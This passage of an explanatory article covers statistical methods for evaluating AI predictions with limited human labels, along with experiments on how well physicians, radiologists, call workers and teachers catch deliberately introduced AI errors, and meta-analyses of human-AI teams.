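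A better model might help, but only to a point, because people don't always give the same answer twice. Respondents had answered the same questions in an earlier round, and the agreement between their two sets of answers was 0.82, where 1 is perfect. The agreement between the model's predictions and their later answers was 0.76. Some of the remaining variance is therefore noise that no prediction could remove.

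Small samples explain part of the shortfall from the maximum. Ye and colleagues trace it mainly to the 25 questions with two possible answers. If 10% of people would say yes, there is a 35% chance that the first ten all say no. The estimated average and variance are then both zero, so the program moves on to other questions just when its estimate for this one is most misleading. The simulation would hardly show this problem because its answers followed a normal distribution, where a misleading average doesn't come with a low variance.

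The method is more useful when questions differ in importance or cost. When Ye and colleagues gave the survey questions different weights, its error at 2,000 labels was 3.2% to 15.4% lower than that of an equal split, depending on how much the weights varied. With unequal costs, the error was 1.8% to 8.0% lower. These weights and costs were invented, but companies often care much more about some questions than others. For a survey of equally important questions, an equal split is simpler and nearly as good. It also avoids a statistical problem, since Ye and colleagues have not fully proved that the usual confidence intervals are valid when earlier answers determine how many more to collect. In their tests, 95% confidence intervals contained the true value 92.4% to 94.8% of the time.

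### Dividing money between a cheap and an expensive rater

The discussion so far has treated machine labels as free. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2025) considers a team that pays for both machine and human labels and wants the most precise estimate of the average for its money. A cheap rater, such as a small language model, scores every case, and an expensive one, such as a person, scores a share *p* of them. Scoring more cases with the cheap rater leaves less money for the expensive one.

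Let *V* be the variance of the expensive ratings and *E* the mean squared difference between the two raters. If the expensive checks are random, the best share is

*p* = √( (cheap cost / expensive cost) · *E* / (*V* − *E*) )

Suppose a machine rating costs 1 cent, an expert rating costs $1, *V* is 0.2, and the machine and expert disagree on 10% of yes-or-no ratings, so *E* is 0.1. Then *p* is √0.01, or 10%. Each case costs 11 cents on average, so $400 pays for about 3,640 cases, of which the expert rates 364. The table compares this with other values of *p* for the same $400.

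| Share rated by the expert | Cases | Expert ratings | Margin of error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20,000 | 200 | 4.4 |
| 10% | about 3,640 | 364 | 3.4 |
| 50% | about 780 | 392 | 3.8 |
| 100%, no machine | 400 | 400 | 4.4 |

If the expert rates 10% of the items, the team could match the precision of 400 expert ratings for about $242. At 1%, the advantage disappears because half of the money goes to the machine and each of the expert's corrections counts 100 times.

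The formula applies only if *E* is clearly smaller than *V*. Otherwise, the expert should be paid to label every case. This would be true for the shop if only 5% of its reviews contained complaints and the model were wrong on 10%. The calculation also assumes an unlimited supply of new cases, whereas a team with a fixed test of 500 questions can't spread its money over 3,640.

When some cases are harder for the cheap rater than others, the best policy makes the chance of getting an expensive rating proportional to the square root of the expected squared difference between the two ratings, as in active statistical inference. Cases above a certain level of uncertainty always get the expensive rating.

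Angelopoulos and colleagues tested both policies on estimates of how often answers by GPT-4 beat answers by Claude 2.1. The active policy reached a typical error of 5 points for about 40% of what expensive ratings alone would have cost. But the expensive rater was itself a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, whose majority verdict over ten attempts counted as the truth. The cheap rater was a smaller model trained to imitate those verdicts on other comparisons, and human verdicts may be harder to imitate.

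Combining the cheap rater with human labels also improved on human labels alone in a test where people judged whether answers to questions were correct and supported by a source. The active policy did little better than checking a fixed share of answers at random, because the cheap rater's stated uncertainty hardly varied from case to case. A version given the cheap rater's actual errors often did much better, so the error score was again the weak point.

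Both policies require estimates of *V* and *E* before they can start. In the comparison of GPT-4 and Claude, Angelopoulos and colleagues could take these estimates from comparisons of other models. Where they had no such data, they had the expensive rater score the first 200 cases. For a win rate, 200 ratings bring the typical error down to 3.5 percentage points or less, so a team without earlier data benefits from these policies only if it needs more precision than that.

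## Physicians who must notice that an AI has failed

Human labels can correct a machine's average only if those labels are right. Many tests of review methods make the stronger assumption that experts repair every error they see, which sets *d* in the net-gain formula to 1. Researchers can check this assumption by deliberately showing experts wrong predictions. In the medical experiments below, experts repaired about 20% to 65% of them.

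### Forty heart sounds

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 physicians to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with advice from an AI. They told all the physicians that the AI had been right 96% of the time in earlier tests, but they had edited its advice to get worse after every ten recordings. For the last ten, they also paired each sound with a picture of a different sound, as a further sign that something was wrong.

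Half of the physicians saw the AI's answer before they classified the sound. The other half answered first, then saw the AI's answer and could change their own. Their first answers also show physicians' accuracy without advice, which did not change significantly during the session.

| Recordings | AI's right answers | AI's false alarms | Abnormal sounds the AI missed | Physicians' accuracy with advice |
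|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 9 | 1 | 0 | 81.5% |
| 11–20 | 6 | 3 | 1 | Above the AI's 60%, below unaided accuracy |
| 21–30 | 5 | 3 | 2 | Above the AI's 50%, below unaided accuracy |
| 31–40 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 58.3% |

There were only two possible answers, so anyone who rejected wrong advice was right, and the last ten recordings measure *d* directly, at 58%. We can roughly estimate *h*, the chance of changing a right answer to a wrong one, from the first ten. The AI got nine of them right, while the physicians averaged 8.1. If they corrected its one error 58% of the time, they must have rejected about 16% of its right answers. At these rates, review leaves accuracy unchanged when the AI is wrong on about 22% of cases. This is consistent with the results, as the physicians did worse than the AI when it was wrong on 10% of recordings and better when it was wrong on 40%.

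After the session, only six of the 48 mentioned without prompting that the AI had become less reliable. When asked directly, 18 said so, although its advice had been wrong on half of the recordings.

Requiring physicians to make a judgment before seeing the AI's answer didn't help. On the last ten recordings, those who judged first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. The groups' patterns over the whole session differed significantly (p = 0.037), but a simple test of the last ten recordings alone gives a p-value of about 0.09, so the evidence that judging first does harm is weak.

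The experiment has several limits. Eighteen of the participants were final-year medical students rather than physicians, although experience did not affect the results. Participants had no patient to examine and almost no medical history. They all saw the AI's error rates in the same rising order, so the effect of the error rate is hard to separate from the effect of time, but their unaided accuracy stayed steady, which makes fatigue an unlikely explanation. The mismatched pictures appeared only when the AI was always wrong, so their effect is unknown. Real programs may also fail less abruptly, and more often on ambiguous cases where a physician would struggle to recognise the error.

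### Trusting an AI that is supposed to be 96% right

Part of the physicians' deference was reasonable, given what Schlicker and colleagues had told them. Suppose a physician is right 75% of the time alone, and the AI really is right 96% of the time, with independent errors. When the two disagree, exactly one of them is right, and the probability that it is the AI is

(0.96 × 0.25) / (0.96 × 0.25 + 0.04 × 0.75) = 0.24 / 0.27 ≈ 89%

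The physician should therefore usually defer to the AI. If the AI's true accuracy is 60%, the same calculation gives 33%, and the physician should usually keep their own answer. But in the procedure described by Schlicker and colleagues, physicians never saw the right answers, so they had no direct way to find out that the AI's accuracy had changed.

Physicians' ratings of their own confidence and of their trust in the AI fit this account. The group that judged first became less confident in their unaided answers before their trust in the AI fell, although those answers were as accurate as before. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the physicians doubted themselves instead of the AI.

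### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice despite available information that would show it is wrong. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) distinguish two kinds of resulting error in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*. An omission error is overlooking a problem because the machine did not flag it. A commission error is acting on a wrong recommendation, such as ordering a biopsy the patient doesn't need. By this definition, a physician who defers because of a false accuracy figure is not necessarily showing automation bias, but one who ignores a picture that plainly doesn't match the sound may be.

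The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The last two columns below are calculated from the published accuracy figures.

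| Readers | Accuracy, right suggestion | Accuracy, wrong suggestion (*d*) | Right suggestions spoiled (*h*) | Break-even error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 20.3% | 51% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 18.7% | 43% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 17.7% | 28% |

With 30% of suggestions wrong, only the very experienced readers would have improved on the AI, and only slightly. Experience helped mainly by raising *d*, while *h* was similar in all three groups. The high *h* may overstate the harm, since some of the "spoiled" ratings may have been defensible choices of a neighbouring category.

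### Call workers who had the original records

De-Arteaga and colleagues found a more encouraging result when they studied a real fault in a program used at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Call workers there decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. From August 2016, the program showed them a risk score from 1 to 20, calculated from administrative records. For the highest-risk cases, workers needed a supervisor's approval to close a call without an investigation. Some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so some scores were too high or too low. The researchers later recalculated the scores that workers should have seen.

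Workers followed the wrong scores less often than the right ones. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher, but only about 30% of the others. The extra investigations seem to have been justified, because more than half of the investigated cases with an underestimated score led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the other investigated cases in this range. Workers also investigated 66% of all cases that the program flagged as mandatory, but only 57% of those it flagged by mistake. But outside this highest-risk group, they showed little sign of correcting scores that were too high.

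The workers had information that did not depend on the faulty calculation. They had heard the call, could look up the original records, and had learned the job before the score existed. Physicians in the heart-sound experiment had little information besides the recording that the AI had supposedly assessed.

The workers may have compensated for the score's errors without noticing them. Someone who reads in the records that a family has a long history of violence can decide to investigate without wondering why the score is only 12. De-Arteaga and colleagues speculate that showing workers the program's inputs might have exposed the fault, but might also have led them to stop checking the original records.

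This evidence comes from past records, and most of the displayed scores were right or nearly right. It also doesn't give an exact value of *d*, because a family whose case the program flagged by mistake may still need a visit.

### The same wrong mark from a colleague or an AI

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, gave 1,339 Greek teachers one marked exercise each to isolate the effect of the AI label. The proposed mark was always 5 out of 10, but the fair mark was 8 in one version and 2 in the other. Teachers could easily work this out from a list showing which of the student's five answers were correct. The researchers randomly told each teacher that the mark came from either a colleague or an AI. The table shows how far the teachers' own marks were from the fair one, on average. A teacher who kept the proposed mark would be 3 points off.

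| Proposed mark | From a colleague | From an AI |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points too low | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| 3 points too high | 1.93 | 1.81 |

Teachers corrected harsh marks less when they believed that an AI had given them. Goulas and colleagues report a 22% larger gap after adjusting for the teachers' characteristics, while the raw averages differ by 14%. For lenient marks, this belief made no statistically significant difference. The newspaper article *Humans Monitoring AI* (Parker, 2026) reverses the main result, saying that teachers corrected the AI more.

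The AI label explains only a small part of the teachers' failure to correct the marks. Teachers removed only 54% of the error when a harsh mark was attributed to a colleague, and 47% when it was attributed to the AI. They did worse on lenient marks under both labels. Seeing any proposed mark may have influenced them, but testing that would require a group who saw no mark. The experiment also can't measure *h*, because no teacher received a correct mark to review.

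Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers accept a harsh AI's marks more readily because harshness makes it seem competent. But teachers rated the AI's ability below the human colleague's for both harsh and lenient marks, so this explanation is doubtful.

### People and AI together

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It used Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores. If the standard deviation is 10 points, a *g* of −0.23 means a loss of 2.3 points.

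| People and AI together, compared with | *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of people alone and AI alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| – in decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| – in creation tasks | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| – where people alone beat the AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| – where the AI alone beat people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

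AI usually helped people, but using only whichever was better, the person or the AI, would have worked better still. Combining them led to a loss in decision tasks, where people choose from fixed options such as "normal" and "abnormal", and a gain in creation tasks, where they produce something open-ended such as a text. The gain comes from only 34 results and could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task is statistically significant.

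Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the importance of skill with three tasks from one study. In two of them, the AI alone was right 73% of the time. People correctly recognised 55% of fake hotel reviews on their own and 69% with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. With photographs of birds, people were right 81% of the time on their own and 90% with the AI. To improve on the AI's 73% by that much, they must have corrected at least 63% of its errors. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are better at judging when to trust the AI.

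In more than 95% of the systems, people made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. Only three experiments assigned people and AI separate subtasks in advance. The average loss therefore doesn't show that selective review fails, and an organisation could still gain by sending people only the cases where they do better than the machine.

The comparison is also slightly biased against the combination. If people and AI are equally good, one will score higher by chance in any given experiment, and Vaccaro and colleagues compare the combination with that inflated score. The age of the studies matters too. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the experiments from 2022 and 2023, taken alone, show no overall effect in either direction.

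In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) argue that most of the experiments gave people little chance to learn when to trust the AI. A typical participant had 30 cases in one session, with no practice and no feedback on the right answers. Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions with such feedback. Berger and colleagues also cite Hullman and colleagues' criticism that in some of these studies even a perfectly rational participant could not have worked out the right answer.

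Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone followed their 2024 meta-analysis with a synthesis of research on generative AI, meaning systems that produce text or images. In *AutoAnalysis* (2026), they pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers and again found that people working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (−0.35). Only 171 results allowed the second comparison, and removing outliers reduced the loss to −0.20. Dividing the work between people and AI was associated with better results on both comparisons. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some errors probably remain. Still, the two syntheses agree, although they share almost no studies.

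### How to measure a reviewer

Neely (2026), in *A human in the loop is not a control*, recommends that companies plant known errors among the cases, as Anthropic did with dangerous commands, and measure how often reviewers catch them. A reviewer who rejects everything would get a perfect score, so the test also needs predictions known to be correct. It should separately count the wrong predictions that reviewers fix and the correct ones they make wrong.

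Suppose a reviewer gets 200 cases, including 60 planted errors, and repairs 42 of the errors but spoils 7 of the 140 right predictions. Then *d* is 70% and *h* is 5%, and review breaks even when 6.7% of predictions are wrong. The 95% confidence intervals run from 57% to 80% for *d* and from 2% to 10% for *h*, so the true break-even point could plausibly lie between 3% and 15%. If the machine is normally wrong on 5% of cases, this test is too small to show whether reviewing an average case helps.

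Measuring how the machine influences reviewers also requires recording their answers without its advice. In *Large language model assistance for report-based carotid plaque AHA classification*, physicians used written reports to classify deposits in neck arteries, with and without a language model. The most common error among junior physicians fell from 88 cases to 21 with the model's help. But in 33 of their 800 readings, an answer that was right without the model became wrong with it. Overall accuracy would not reveal these 33 readings, because the larger number of improvements would offset them.

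The share of planted errors also matters, because reviewers who expect 30% of cases to be wrong may search harder than those who meet an error once a week. Schlicker and colleagues note that vigilance is especially hard to maintain when a system has worked flawlessly so far. A company could test the effect of the error rate by randomly assigning reviewers to sets with 2%, 10% or 30% errors, using the same planted errors in each. Low rates make the test more expensive, because a set with 60 planted errors needs 200 cases at 30% but 3,000 at 2%.

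Planted errors should also resemble the machine's real mistakes. Reviewers may spot an absurd diagnosis and still miss the plausible but wrong ones that the machine produces. In live work, someone must remove any planted error that the reviewer missed before it affects a patient or customer.

### Explanations and feedback

The 2024 meta-analysis found no significant effect of explaining the AI's advice. In *AutoAnalysis*, explanations were associated with a larger gain over people working alone, but this doesn't show that they help people catch errors. Explanations may just persuade people to follow an AI that is usually right, which would do harm when the AI is wrong. In an older experiment reported in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, advice from a systematically biased AI lowered clinicians' accuracy to 61.7%. Adding explanations did not significantly improve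 it (63.9%).

Explanations may work better if people also learn the right answers. When Berger and colleagues reanalysed the 2024 data, people working with AI had a *g* of +0.30 relative to the better of people or AI alone when they received both explanations and feedback, and −0.31 when they received explanations without feedback. The positive figure is uncertain, with an interval from −0.18 to 0.48. No study in the data varied feedback experimentally, so other differences between the studies could explain the result.

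Giving reviewers feedback is hard when the correct answer becomes known late or never. Planted errors could help, because a company can tell reviewers immediately which ones they missed.

### First judgments, training and fewer cases

Two other sources also give little reason to expect much benefit from making clinicians judge a case before they see the AI's opinion. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial with 70 clinicians, those who saw the AI's opinion first reached 85% accuracy and those who gave their own first reached 82%, a difference that was not significant. Both groups beat the 75% that clinicians achieved with their usual tools, but the AI alone scored 90%. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* cites a meta-analysis of 52 health-care studies, which found that considering the AI's output alongside one's own assessment worked better than handing a case from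 the AI to a person or the reverse.

Physicians who first judge a case themselves can see whether they disagree with the AI, but not which of them is right. A program can sometimes decide this better. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* reports that statistically combined diagnoses from physicians and language models were more accurate than those from physicians or models alone. Such a program would still need recent results, because a weight based on the AI's past accuracy would be too high after a sudden failure.

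Training has not been a reliable safeguard either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial that compared advice containing errors with error-free advice. According to the newsletter AI-Rx, the 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of AI training, and half of them received advice with planted errors in three of six cases. AI-Rx concludes that training doesn't prevent automation bias, but because everyone in the trial had the training, the trial can't show whether untrained physicians would have done worse.

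None of these experiments tested whether people catch more errors when they have fewer cases to review. Reviewers with fewer cases would need a considerably higher *d* to repair as many errors. Suppose a ranked queue of 200 cases contains 60 errors, 40 of them in the first 100 cases. A reviewer with a *d* of 60% repairs 36 errors in the full queue. The reviewer would need a *d* of 90% to repair as many from the first 100 cases alone. A company could test whether shorter queues raise *d* by randomly varying queue length and planting errors at the same rate in each queue.

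### Finding a failure in the combined records

Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers also monitor AI systems, because they can see patterns across many patients. Suppose again that physicians alone are right 75% of the time, and that the AI's accuracy falls from 90% to 60%. If their errors are independent, physicians and the AI would disagree in 45% of cases instead of 30%. A physician with ten cases would see an average of 4.5 disagreements instead of 3, but would have a 15% chance of seeing five or more even if the AI were working properly. A hospital with 480 cases would see an average of 216 disagreements instead of 144, an increase of 72, while chance would usually explain a difference of only about 20.

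Tracking disagreement between physicians and an AI to detect the AI's failures works best if physicians record their own answer before they see the AI's, because otherwise no disagreement is recorded when they follow wrong advice. A first judgment may therefore be useful for monitoring even if it doesn't improve the physician's final answer. More disagreement could also come from new staff or a different mix of patients, so to find the cause, the hospital would have to check a random sample of the disputed cases against a reliable diagnosis.
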